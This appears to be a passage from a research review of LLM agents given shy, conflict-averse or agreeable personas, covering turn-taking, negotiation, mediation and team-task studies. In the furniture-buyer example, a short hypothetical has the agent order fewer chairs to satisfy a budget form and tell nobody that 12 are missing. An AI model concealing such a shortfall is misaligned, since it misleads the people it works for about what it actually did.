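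Once an agent wanted to speak, these ratings had little effect on whether it got the floor. The rules for taking turns mattered more. The odds of getting the floor were 3.34 times higher when agents asked for it than when they spoke in rotation.

Yang and colleagues gave their personas different attitudes to climate change or different positions on whether to support the requirement, but did not assign personality traits. The link between silence pressure and reluctance may also partly reflect the model's tendency to be consistent, because it reported both in the same private state. A model that has just rated the risk of isolation as high is likely to then decide to keep quiet.

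### Two agents in games of suspicion

In Mafia and the similar game Werewolf, most players try to identify a few secret enemies by talking, and both silence and chatter can look suspicious. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) built an agent on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, that played Mafia with people in a group chat. One call to the model decided whether to wait or send a message, and a second call wrote the message only if the first chose to send one. The agent therefore decided whether to speak before it had a particular remark to make or hold back.

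Over 21 games with 64 human participants, the agent sent an average of 4.28 messages per daytime phase, compared with 4.54 for human players. After the games, the human players correctly identified the AI in 59.6 per cent of their guesses.

The program helped to produce this average. It compared the agent's share of the messages with 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of active players. If the agent's share was lower, the next prompt urged it to be as talkative as the others, and if higher, to let others speak. The prompts that Eckhaus and colleagues print also give the agent "an outgoing personality", and they did not test any other. Changing "outgoing" to "shy" would conflict with the program's instruction to speak up whenever the agent fell behind.

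Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, adapted the Inner Thoughts framework to Werewolf, using the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. The rules of their competition allow each agent four messages per day. For each decision, the agent writes one quick reaction and three considered thoughts, and rates them from 1 to 5. The rating takes into account the risk of attracting suspicion or revealing a secret. The agent then responds according to whose turn it is:

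- If someone has addressed the agent, it always speaks.
- If anyone may speak, it needs a considered thought rated at least 4.0.
- If the others expect someone else to answer, it needs at least 4.3.

When no considered thought qualifies, the agent may still offer its quick reaction. Ten people watched replays of 60 games, half of which used a simpler agent that spoke 30 per cent of the time when anyone could speak. Viewers rated the new agent higher on average on all six questions, including 3.9 against 3.3 out of 7 for the timing of speech and silence, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When asked which version seemed more natural, four viewers chose the simpler agent, three chose the new one and three saw no difference.

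Viewers' main complaint was that the new agent left questions unanswered. Tanaka and colleagues blame its slowness, since it needed five calls to the model for each decision, compared with two for the simpler agent. A slow agent can therefore look shy even if its prompt doesn't mention shyness.

The competition assigned each agent a personality, which Tanaka and colleagues used to give it a speaking style. But every agent had the same two thresholds, and the researchers did not compare how often different personalities spoke. They suggest adjusting the thresholds to each character in future, for instance by making talkative characters more likely to interrupt.

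### The furniture buyer in a meeting

Suppose the furniture buyer joins a meeting with four other agents, representing finance, facilities, design and management. The buyer knows the chairs will cost £1,000 over budget, but the others are discussing colours. The meeting has 20 openings, when anyone may speak. At each one, the buyer writes a private thought and rates its willingness to express it. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

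Two thoughts get a rating of 1, five get 2, six get 3, five get 4 and two get 5. The warning about the budget is one of the two rated 5. The threshold determines how many of the 20 thoughts the buyer tries to express:

| Threshold | Thoughts that reach it | Share of openings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 7 | 35% |
| 5 | 2 | 10% |

Let 4 be the threshold for an ordinary buyer and 5 the threshold for a shy one. The buyer still has to get the floor. If each of the other four agents independently wants to speak at 35 per cent of the openings, and the program chooses at random among those who want to, the buyer's chance of being chosen when it asks is:

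> (1 − 0.65⁵) ÷ (5 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

The speaking rate is the share of openings at which the buyer wants to speak, multiplied by this chance:

> ordinary buyer: 0.35 × 0.51 ≈ 0.18, or 3.5 messages in 20 openings
>
> shy buyer: 0.10 × 0.51 ≈ 0.05, or 1 message in 20 openings

With fixed turns, each buyer would speak four times. The shy buyer would have four chances to mention the budget, but it might praise the colours instead.

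The developer could instead keep the threshold at 4 and put the shyness in the system prompt. If the trait instruction lowers every rating by one point, the two thoughts rated 5 drop to 4 and still qualify, while the others fail. The buyer again wants to speak at 10 per cent of the openings, so the developer can't tell from the number of messages whether the prompt or the program made it quiet. If the developer makes both changes, no thought reaches the threshold, and the buyer keeps its warning about the budget to itself.

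Other rules could weaken the trait. In the original Inner Thoughts framework, the motivation to speak grows by 2 per cent with every step the agent stays silent, so a thought rated 4 would pass a threshold of 5 after 12 steps. The Mafia program would prompt the shy buyer to talk whenever it had sent less than a fifth of the messages. If the manager asked the buyer directly whether the price was acceptable, the Werewolf rule would make it answer, but a conflict-averse buyer might say yes.

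*A Generative Model of Group Conversation* (2017) describes a model with separate hand-written rules for shy and conflict-averse agents. "Reticent" agents contribute only when someone engages them directly. "People-pleaser" agents don't talk over others and may state an opinion they don't hold in order to agree.

### Experiments that count turns

To find out whether a trait instruction makes an agent speak less, an experiment has to change only the instruction, let the agent pass, and count its messages. Such experiments are scarce, and none of these studies meets all three conditions:

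| Study | Could the agent stay silent? | Personality in the prompt | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No | High or low extraversion or agreeableness | Length and influence |
| Wilson and colleagues | The routine told it to comment | Four contrasting characters | Words per post or comment |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, in some versions | Opinions, but no traits | Wanting to speak and getting the floor |
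| Eckhaus and colleagues | Yes | Outgoing, never varied | Number of messages |
| Tanaka and colleagues | Yes, unless addressed | Assigned profiles, with the same thresholds for all | Viewers' ratings |
| Samadi and Nixon | Yes | One high trait at a time | Number of messages |

Samadi and Nixon come closest, but their program used different thresholds for different personalities. As the furniture buyer's meeting shows, a threshold alone can make one agent speak less than another.

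Experiments with a single partner usually don't measure how often the agent speaks. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (2025), animated characters with an introverted persona gave shorter replies than extraverted ones in both a negotiation and an ice-breaking chat. The introverted characters also used more tentative words in the chat and were more likely to look away in the negotiation.

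*The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (2024) reports turn counts for the people who talked to the agent, not for the agent itself. People initiated an average of 2.78 turns per question with an extraverted agent and 2.27 with an introverted one. A reserved agent may therefore make its partner quieter too, which would complicate counting turns in a group.

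## Bargaining and disputes between agents with assigned traits

In a negotiation, a conflict-averse agent has several ways to avoid an argument, and most of them cost money. Suppose the furniture buyer is haggling over the price of each chair. It hopes to pay £75 and can go up to £85. The supplier is asking £90 but would accept £77, and neither side knows the other's limit. Compared with a firmer buyer, a conflict-averse one might do any of the following:

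- **Open weakly.** It starts at £80 instead of £77, so as not to offend the supplier. (A conflict-averse seller would open lower than a firm one.)
- **Concede sooner.** It raises its offer after one refusal, when a firmer buyer would first ask for a reason.
- **Accept worse terms.** It agrees to £84, although the supplier would have come down to £80.
- **Leave.** It thanks the supplier and ends the talks without buying anything.

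Leaving the talks counts as avoiding, and the other three behaviors count as accommodating. Comparing only the final prices misses the buyers that left, so the share of talks that end in a deal matters too.

An agent that wants to minimise conflict can still collaborate. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), where agents buy and sell a single item, the cooperative persona seeks to minimise conflict but also aims for a result that benefits both sides.

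### Agreeableness and concessions

Huang and Hadfi (2024), in *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, turned these habits into numbers. They measured how well a buyer did as follows:

> buyer's utility = (highest acceptable price − deal price) ÷ (highest acceptable price − ideal price)

The furniture buyer gets 0.4 from a deal at £81 but only 0.1 from a deal at £84. The seller's utility works the same way in reverse. Joint utility measures how fair the price is to both sides:

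> joint utility = (deal price − seller's lowest price) × (buyer's highest price − deal price) ÷ (buyer's highest price − seller's lowest price)²

It peaks at 0.25 when the price is halfway between the two limits, here £81, and falls to 0.11 at £84. Huang and Hadfi also counted deals and rounds, and they calculated a concession rate that covers the opening offer as well as the later ones:

> buyer's concession rate = sum over all offers of log[(offer − ideal price) ÷ (highest acceptable price − ideal price)]

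A higher score is meant to show that a buyer conceded more. A buyer that offers £77, £79 and £81 scores −3.04, while one that offers £80, £82 and £84 scores −1.16. But nearly every offer adds a negative number to the score, so shorter negotiations also score higher. A buyer whose only offer is £77, which the supplier accepts, scores −1.61 and so appears to have conceded more than the buyer that went up to £81.

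GPT-4 played both buyer and seller in 1,499 negotiations over 60 items from the classified-ads site Craigslist. Each agent had a random level of each Big Five trait, which its prompt expressed in 15 adjectives. A negotiation ended when the agents made a deal, one of them walked away, or they reached the limit of 20 rounds. The table shows how strongly agreeableness and neuroticism correlated with each measure.

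| Measure | Agreeable buyer | Agreeable seller | Neurotic buyer | Neurotic seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own utility | −0.056 | −0.262 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| Joint utility | 0.054 | 0.118 | −0.058 | 0.017 |
| Concession rate | 0.051 | 0.261 | −0.020 | −0.074 |
| Reaching a deal | 0.065 | 0.052 | −0.007 | 0.021 |
| Number of rounds | −0.136 | −0.223 | 0.019 | −0.003 |

Of the three traits that make up a shy, conflict-averse agent, only agreeableness made the agent concede more. Agreeable sellers made larger concessions, settled sooner and earned less. Shorter talks may explain part of the higher concession rate, but not the loss of utility, which depends on the price. The effects were mild, and most were much weaker for buyers. Neurotic sellers conceded slightly less than calm ones, and extraversion made no significant difference to either side's utility.

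The adjectives for high agreeableness include "generous", and those for low agreeableness include "stingy". In a price negotiation, telling an agent that it is "very generous" comes close to telling it to charge less.

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites research by Barry and Friedman, who found that agreeableness and extraversion were both drawbacks for people bargaining over a single price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither was a drawback when the two sides could trade across several issues. GPT-4 reproduced the drawback of agreeableness but not that of extraversion. The number of issues also matters in bargaining between agents. In the 1,500 simulations of *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024), agents reached agreement more often when the issues were complex and the two sides valued them differently, and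 aggressive bargaining gained less in those cases.

### The Sotopia experiments

Sotopia is a platform for simulated conversations in which each agent has a character and a private goal. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) used it in *SOTOPIA-S4* to simulate a candidate and an AI hiring manager negotiating the salary and start date of a job offer. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal in 95 per cent of runs, and disagreeable candidates never did. Introverted and extraverted candidates each reached one in 60 per cent of runs.

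The agreeable candidates also scored more points, averaging 5,228 compared with 4,180 for the disagreeable candidates, which is the reverse of what Huang and Hadfi found for utility. But the disagreeable candidates made no deals, so the points can't simply be the value of a signed contract. This result is therefore weak evidence that agreeable agents bargain well.

Cohen, Su and colleagues (2025) ran two larger experiments on the same platform for *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues*. In the first, GPT-4o mini haggled over items from Craigslist in 8,686 conversations, which a model scored on seven scales. Agents scored better with higher levels of every trait except neuroticism. The effects were significant for believability, goal completion, knowledge and the overall score, but not for financial benefit. Believability changed most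 consistently, but it measures whether an agent acts naturally and in line with its profile, so a trait can improve that score without improving the deal.

The second experiment repeated the job offer with GPT-4o in 1,280 conversations, varying the candidate's agreeableness and extraversion. Agreeable and extraverted candidates used more joyful language and rated the AI manager more highly in a questionnaire afterwards. Extraverted candidates also used more language expressing fear and uncertainty, such as "probably" for the latter. Lowering extraversion to make an agent shy may therefore make it sound less hesitant, at least in this setting.

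### Avoiding and accommodating in mediation

Chen and colleagues assigned the Thomas-Kilmann styles, rather than trait adjectives, to the parties in their simulated civil disputes, which they ran mainly on DeepSeek-V3. The parties state their claims, a mediator proposes a solution, and everyone bargains for up to five rounds before the mediator presents a final version. Each party then accepts it, rejects it or remains undecided, and rates its own satisfaction. The mediation succeeds only if everyone accepts. A judge model reads the whole conversation and rates how far the parties agreed on the main issues (consensus) and how likely they are to end up in court.

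These are the results when all parties had the same style. All columns except success use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Style | Success | Satisfaction | Consensus | Risk of going to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 54.77 | 70.96 | 24.00 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.35 | 75.50 | 16.75 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.73 | 60.75 | 25.50 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.67 | 75.25 | 19.25 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.10 | 76.25 | 19.00 |
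| Competing | 11% | 35.00 | 33.00 | 64.00 |

Accommodating parties nearly always settled. Avoiding parties usually left the dispute unresolved without escalating it, and their risk of going to court was hardly higher than that of parties with no assigned style. Success fell to 54 per cent when only one party was avoiding, compared with 88 per cent when only one was accommodating.

Accommodating parties reached almost as much consensus as collaborating ones but were less satisfied. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, where parties agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied because they have suppressed their own needs to avoid conflict. A developer can therefore see a high agreement rate even when the agent is accepting bad deals for its own side.

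The evidence for this idea is thinner than the evidence that avoiders fail to settle. Accommodating parties were only 1.42 points less satisfied than parties with no style. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with another model, GLM-4-Plus, but accommodating parties in that run were slightly more satisfied than those with no style (68.01 compared with 66.87). The satisfaction scores also average all the parties in a dispute, so one party's loss from giving way can cancel out the other's gain.

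Satisfaction was also hard to judge. When legal experts rated 50 cases, their agreement with DeepSeek-V3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.36 for satisfaction, 0.52 for consensus and 0.67 for the risk of going to court. The experts' agreement with one another on satisfaction was similarly low, at 0.34.

Agents assigned an avoiding style did better when they could change it. In 100 of the disputes, Chen and colleagues let each agent reconsider its style after every turn. The success rate of parties that started as avoiders rose from 36 to 85 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, and from 45 to 64 per cent with GLM-4-Plus. Accommodating parties had less to gain from changing, since their success rate with DeepSeek-V3 was already 95 per cent and stayed there.

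### The comparison with human disputes

Chen and colleagues had no comparison group of people assigned the same styles, but Kwon and colleagues had human data for the jersey dispute, which comes from KODIS, a collection of disputes that paid online participants acted out. They used the 248 conversations in which both people had completed a personality questionnaire, and sampled the agents' traits from the human distribution so that very agreeable agents were about as common as very agreeable people. The prompts expressed these traits with 15 adjectives, as in Huang and Hadfi's experiment. GPT-4o mini acted out 500 disputes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash acted out 250 each.

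Each side's score, from 0 to 100, depended on how important it considered five issues: the refund, the two sides' negative reviews and an apology from each. Besides counting cooperative and competitive turns, Kwon and colleagues measured how each side responded to the other:

> escalation = competitive replies to non-competitive turns ÷ partner's non-competitive turns
>
> de-escalation = non-competitive replies to competitive turns ÷ partner's competitive turns

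A conflict-averse agent should rarely escalate and often de-escalate. For each measure, a regression estimated the separate effects of a negotiator's own five traits, the partner's five traits and the role of buyer or seller. The table shows the significant effects of a negotiator's own traits.

| Measure | People | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of agreeableness on score | None | −2.50 | −4.48 | −4.38 |
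| More likely to accept the final offer | Less neurotic side | More introverted side | No trait | No trait |
| More likely to walk away | No trait | Not tested | More neurotic side | More open side |
| More competitive turns | Extraverted | No trait | Extraverted | Extraverted or neurotic |
| More escalation | No trait | Disagreeable or neurotic | No trait | Disagreeable |

In all three models, agreeable agents got worse results, while no trait predicted people's scores. Neuroticism mattered more for people. Kwon and colleagues report that neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer and that their partners were more likely to, and suggest that the partners were appeasing them. Only one side accepts the final offer, so both findings mean that the less neurotic side usually accepted.

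Some of the models' results matched the human ones more closely. GPT-4o mini and Gemini reproduced the link between extraversion and competitive turns. Among both human and GPT-4o mini buyers, agreeable ones were less likely than disagreeable ones to be the side that accepted.

The models had their own ways of arguing, apart from their assigned traits. People mostly stated or asked for facts and brought in proposals and concessions later. The models relied more on proposals from the start and conceded more. Claude used facts more than the other models and strongly favoured de-escalation, while GPT-4o mini escalated readily. Gemini made more threats and accusations. These differences were larger than those between high and low levels of a trait.

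Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, ran the same dispute with GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-4o mini. Gemini's talks ended in a walk-away 53 per cent of the time, and Claude's almost never did. Yet Claude's language was the angriest, more than twice as angry as people's by a program's estimate. Angry wording is therefore a poor sign that an agent will walk away.

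In the 2026 experiment, the researchers instructed every agent to include at least one compromise or concession whenever it rejected an offer, so some of the early concessions merely followed this instruction. They also gave agreeable agents a stronger interest in an apology, because agreeable people in KODIS had one. This changed how the program calculated those agents' scores, which may explain part of the link between agreeableness and low scores.

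### Simulated candidates and real ones

KODIS compares disputes between agents with disputes between people. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had people negotiate with an AI agent whose goals only partly matched theirs. They first ran 2,000 Sotopia simulations in which GPT-4o played both the AI and its human partner, then had 290 people take the partner's role. Two of the five scenarios involved job offers, and in the other three the AI had a reason to hide something, such as a product's drawbacks.

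The simulated partners had high or low agreeableness and extraversion. The researchers also varied five features of the AI, including its warmth and its transparency. A transparent AI occasionally showed the partner its private reasoning.

In the simulated job offers, the partner's personality had the strongest effects. Extraverted candidates had warmer conversations, and agreeable ones used more empathic language but scored fewer points. This contradicts the earlier result of Zhou and colleagues, although both experiments used Sotopia and nearly the same job offer. With real participants, the AI's features mattered more than personality, and transparency mattered most. Showing the AI's reasoning lowered the points score when the two sides' interests were directly opposed and raised it when they had more room to trade. In both cases, participants who saw the reasoning considered the AI less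 truthful.

The simulation may have exaggerated the importance of personality, but the study had too few participants low in agreeableness to show this for that trait. Only 25 of the 290 were low, and only four of those were in the job offer with directly opposed interests. The comparison is fairer for extraversion, since 118 participants were high and 172 were low. In the job offers, extraversion moderately improved real participants' points and ratings, in line with the simulations.

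The analysis searched for a network of causes and compared their strength, but it didn't test individual links for statistical significance. It also used only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may better simulate people's reactions to an AI.

### Human conduct or a stereotype

Agents could match psychological theory without behaving like people. A language model's training data probably includes the claim that agreeable people make poor hagglers, so an agent told to be agreeable could haggle poorly even if agreeable people don't. Researchers often treat such a match as evidence that agents behave like people, but comparing agents and people under the same conditions is a stronger test. The KODIS study comes closest to doing this.

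Its results favour the stereotype, though less clearly than the table suggests. The estimated effect of agreeableness on human scores was 0.69, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. That makes an effect as large as Gemini's or GPT-4o mini's unlikely in people, but it doesn't rule out one the size of Claude's. Agreeableness may lower people's scores by an amount too small to detect with 248 conversations.

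The deals in *SOTOPIA-S4* look much more like a caricature, because a trait that decides whether 95 per cent of candidates or none of them get a job has a far stronger effect than the weak correlations between personality and conflict style in people would suggest. People with the same trait also differ from one another. In the 2025 KODIS comparison, the way anger rose and fell varied more among human pairs than among pairs of agents.

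The stereotype of a shy negotiator is least accurate about anxiety, which one would expect to make a person give in. In KODIS, the more neurotic side was less likely to accept, and Huang and Hadfi's neurotic sellers conceded slightly less. Irritability, which is part of neuroticism, may explain both results. A developer who adds "neurotic" to an agreeable persona to make it yield could end up with a firmer negotiator.

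Vaccaro and Curhan value agents partly because they can combine traits that people rarely combine, such as high warmth and high dominance. They propose giving agents numerical levels of both, but warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80. They also recommend checking large simulations against smaller human samples. On their two dimensions, a conflict-averse agent would be low in dominance, and its level of warmth would help distinguish accommodating the other side from avoiding the conflict.

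The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes a design that could test an agent with an assigned trait against several opponents. Elfenbein and colleagues divided nearly 150 MBA students into groups of four or five, and each student negotiated with every other member of the group, using a different simulation each time.

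## How the task weakens or amplifies an assigned trait

A negotiation can't end in a deal unless someone accepts an offer, so a trait that makes an agent more or less willing to accept directly affects the result. In other kinds of work, traits affect the result less directly. For example, a programmer who is very difficult in meetings can still write code that runs.

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, gave the same trait instruction to teams of agents doing three kinds of work. The instruction prevented nearly every deal in bargaining and badly damaged most of the research discussions. The programming teams argued constantly, but most got about as much done as they did without it.

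### One trait in three tasks

Keluskar and colleagues set agreeableness by placing graded adjectives from Serapio-García and colleagues at the start of every agent's system prompt. Disagreeable agents were described as "very" unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. Agreeable agents were described with the seven opposite adjectives, also preceded by "very", and baseline agents had no assigned personality. All agents in a team had the same personality. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2024 or 2025.

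The tasks came from MultiAgentBench, a public set of tests for groups of agents. In coding, three agents developed a computer game over up to five rounds of planning, discussion and work on a shared file. In research, five agents discussed a field until they had an idea for a new study. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller haggled over a consumer product by making offers, accepting them or ending the talks. A judge model counted the milestones that coding and research teams reached, while bargaining was measured by the share of talks that ended in a deal.

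To measure how the agents talked, the researchers had GPT-4o mini label each part of a message as a question, a disagreement, a suggestion or an acknowledgement of someone else's contribution. They then calculated the share of exploratory messages, φ:

> φ = (questions + disagreements + suggestions) ÷ (questions + disagreements + suggestions + acknowledgements)

Among GPT-4o's coding teams, the baseline teams produced 15 questions, no disagreements, 29 suggestions and 56 acknowledgements per 100 labels, so φ was 44 ÷ 100, or 0.44. The disagreeable teams produced 10 questions, 45 disagreements, 39 suggestions and 7 acknowledgements, so φ was 0.93 (the counts add up to 101 because of rounding).

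"Exploratory" is too favourable a term for some of this behaviour. One disagreeable Claude agent addressed a teammate as "you incompetent fool", and φ does not separate an insult like that from a careful objection. A second judge model, Kimi K2.6, agreed with 88 to 94 per cent of the labels it checked, so the labels themselves seem sound.

The table gives the figures from the paper's summary of all three tasks, with the baseline first and the disagreeable teams second. Some baselines differ slightly in the paper's more detailed tables.

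| Model | φ in coding | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Talks ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 → 0.93 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 40% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 → 0.93 | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 0.44 → 0.93 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | No deals at baseline |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.68 → 0.95 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |

Only Grok-3 lost a statistically significant number of coding milestones. In research, GPT-4o lost two thirds of its milestones, and only Claude lost none.

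The lack of a significant change in coding is weak evidence that performance was unaffected. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also reached fewer milestones on average, and the margins of error were wide. For GPT-4o, they ranged from a small improvement to a loss of about 1.5 standard deviations, which would be very large. Keluskar and colleagues also report that code quality did not get worse, but a judge had given the baseline GPT-4o teams 1 out of 5 every time, so their score could not fall.

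### Why code might protect the result

Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference to what each team has to produce. A coding agent can write anything to its teammates, but it contributes to the game through structured actions that revise the shared file. The program that runs the test extracts code from these actions only if it has the right format. The code must also follow the rules of the programming language and meet the task's specification. These constraints limit what the team can produce, however badly its members get along, and their insults appear only in their messages to each other.

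A research proposal has no such constraints. It is ordinary text that comes out of the discussion, and the team won't adopt any idea if its members don't acknowledge one another's ideas. DeepSeek's teams had this problem even though they showed little open hostility and rarely disagreed. They kept making new suggestions, and their research suffered too. Bargaining does have structured actions, but one of them is "accept", and the trait directly affects whether an agent chooses it.

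This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the result's format. The research teams had five members and the coding teams three, and the tasks differed in many other ways. Claude's research teams also did as well as ever without the protection of a fixed format, and Grok-3's coding teams did worse even with it. A better test would have the same team answer the same research question twice, once in free text and once in a form with required fields.

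Such a form could restrain a timid agent as well as a hostile one. Suppose the furniture buyer has to order its 200 chairs through a form that rejects any total above £17,000. It can no longer give in to the supplier and pay £18,000, but it may still avoid conflict in a way the form doesn't check. For example, it could order 188 chairs at £90 each, for a total of £16,920, and tell nobody that 12 are missing.

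### Harsh words and neutral words

Keluskar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more flattering prompt to separate the effect of disagreeableness from the effect of the original prompt's nasty adjectives. The new prompt read, "You are direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and prefer efficiency over diplomacy."

All the models had talked in much the same way with the harsh adjectives, with φ at about 0.93, but they differed with the neutral wording. In coding, φ was 0.44 for Grok-3 (the same as its baseline), 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for DeepSeek. GPT-4o and Grok-3 no longer produced any disagreements.

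The task results recovered less evenly. The research figures here come from the paper's table on neutral wording. The bargaining figures come from its table of acceptance rates, where Claude's baseline is 31 per cent instead of 40.

| Model | Research milestones: baseline | Harsh | Neutral | Deals: baseline | Harsh | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.47 | 3.53 | 8.90 | 37% | 1% | 16% |
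| Grok-3 | 17.00 | 11.83 | 12.40 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.75 | 5.82 | 6.10 | 18% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.47 | 10.83 | 12.80 | 31% | 0% | 10% |

With neutral wording, GPT-4o recovered about three quarters of its loss in research, but Grok-3 recovered only about a tenth and DeepSeek even less. In bargaining, the neutrally worded trait still eliminated more than half of each model's deals. The harsh words therefore caused only part of the effect, and how much they added depended on the model.

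Keluskar and colleagues warn that other studies that use such adjectives may partly measure how a model responds to unpleasant words. This could easily be true of the obedience experiment by Zakazov and colleagues. Wang and colleagues wrote their balanced personality descriptions because of this finding.

The neutral prompt changed the meaning as well as the tone. Nothing in it corresponds to "selfish" or "distrustful", so some of the recovery may have come from describing a more trusting person. "Skeptical of consensus" is also close to an instruction not to agree. The experiment used only one neutral wording, so it can't separate these influences.

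A prompt for a shy agent needs the same check. Its adjectives are less brutal, but "timid" and "self-conscious" still sound like faults, unlike "reserved" and "considerate". If an agent withholds a warning only when its prompt contains the unflattering words, it may be responding to those words rather than to shyness.

### Haggling without accepting

A disagreeable agent that never makes a deal might have taken "very uncooperative" as an order to refuse. Keluskar and colleagues tested this with a third kind of agent, told to keep making proposals but never accept one. They counted how often each kind of agent moved away from its opening offer.

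GPT-4o's disagreeable agents moved in 90 per cent of talks, almost as often as its baseline agents (95 per cent) and more often than its agents with orders never to accept (63 per cent). The disagreeable agents haggled normally and then declined to close a deal. DeepSeek showed the reverse pattern. Its agents with orders never to accept moved in 87 per cent of talks, about the same as its baseline, but its disagreeable agents moved in only 47 per cent. Claude's agents with orders never to accept ended the talks on the first turn and never moved, while its disagreeable agents moved in 36 per cent.

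The trait had different effects in these models, none of which amounted to a flat refusal. In GPT-4o it mainly affected the final decision. In DeepSeek it also made agents stick to their opening price. The deal rate doesn't show this difference because it was close to zero for both models.

A conflict-averse agent needs to be compared with a matching control, an agent instructed to accept the first offer it gets. If the two behave alike, the developer could have written that rule instead of describing a personality.

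### More agreeable than the default

High agreeableness had much less effect than low agreeableness. It barely changed how most of the models talked and made no significant difference to coding or research. Keluskar and colleagues suggest this is because post-training has already made the models cooperative, so only an instruction to be disagreeable works against that training. They conclude that personality prompts are mainly a way to make agents adversarial.

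The bargaining results don't fit this conclusion. Agreeable agents running on GPT-4o reached a deal in 71 per cent of talks, up from 37 per cent. The rate rose from 31 to 60 per cent with Claude and from 18 to 26 per cent with DeepSeek. Keluskar and colleagues count only the GPT-4o result as a significant effect of high agreeableness, but Claude's rise is nearly as large, and the margins of error for its two rates don't overlap.

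This is probably because bargaining left more room for the agent to become more accommodating. A teammate who already acknowledges everyone's ideas can't become much more accommodating, but a seller whose role is to get a good price starts out fairly stubborn, even if the underlying model is obliging by default. An instruction to avoid conflict may therefore seem to do nothing in friendly teamwork and then take effect when the agent has to hold out against someone, so tests on cooperative tasks would miss it.

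GPT-4o's agreeable agents also reached deals faster, in an average of 2.7 rounds compared with 3.2 at baseline. Buyer and seller were equally agreeable in these talks, so the figures don't cover an agreeable buyer facing a seller who bargains hard.

Keluskar and colleagues did not test extraversion or neuroticism, so their results cannot show what shyness would do. The other two traits they tested, conscientiousness and openness, had no significant effect on coding milestones in either direction.

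### One difficult agent in a team

Teams in which everyone is hostile are rare in practice, but developers sometimes add a single critic to stop a group from agreeing too soon. Wang and colleagues cite a team with one specialist for each Big Five trait. Its designers reported large gains in reasoning but did not check that the agents showed the traits. In a small pilot, Keluskar and colleagues placed one disagreeable agent in the first, second or third position in an otherwise ordinary team. The table shows the average number of milestones.

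| Model and task | No disagreeable agent | First only | Second only | Third only | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, coding | 11.05 | 10.90 | 10.70 | 9.30 | 9.50 |
| GPT-4o, research | 10.47 | 9.70 | 4.20 | 7.60 | 3.53 |
| Grok-3, coding | 14.15 | 12.30 | 7.10 | 7.60 | 10.90 |
| Grok-3, research | 17.00 | 13.60 | 12.90 | 13.10 | 11.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, coding | 12.06 | 9.20 | 5.33 | 10.10 | 8.80 |
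| DeepSeek V3.1, research | 9.75 | 6.10 | 7.67 | 4.00 | 5.82 |

Keluskar and colleagues recommend making the critic the team leader, and they say such a team can match or slightly outperform an ordinary one. The lead was the least harmful position for GPT-4o and Grok-3, though not for DeepSeek. But no team with a disagreeable leader did better than the ordinary team, so the pilot offers no evidence that a hostile critic helps. In Grok-3's coding teams, one disagreeable agent in second or third place did more damage than making every agent disagreeable.

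The critic in this pilot was "very unkind" and "very selfish", which isn't what most developers mean by a critic. An agent that politely questions the first proposal might do better. An experiment with one very timid agent among ordinary ones would show whether a team does worse when a member doesn't raise objections.

### Capability and safety scores

Trait prompts shift scores on knowledge and safety benchmarks, even though these usually consist of fixed questions that a model answers alone, with no conversation for a trait to spoil. Low conscientiousness tends to lower the scores, as steering towards neuroticism did in Deng and colleagues' tests. The model may score lower because it answers as a careless or panicky character would, rather than because it knows less.

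Capability and safety can also change separately. In the coding task, the share of Claude's message segments with hostile language rose from 11.6 to 43.1 per cent when its agents were disagreeable, yet its milestones stayed the same. A developer who checked only the finished game would have missed the hostility. GPT-4o's agents disagreed nearly as often as Claude's but used no hostile language. One GPT-4o agent agreed to look at a colleague's code while doubting that it met "the standards required for this project".

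### Pairing people with AI personalities

When an agent's teammate is a person, the effect of a trait may depend on who that person is. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 1,258 people in the United States each spend 40 minutes creating advertisements with a GPT-4o agent. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and discloses that Ju and Aral co-founded a company that develops personalised AI.

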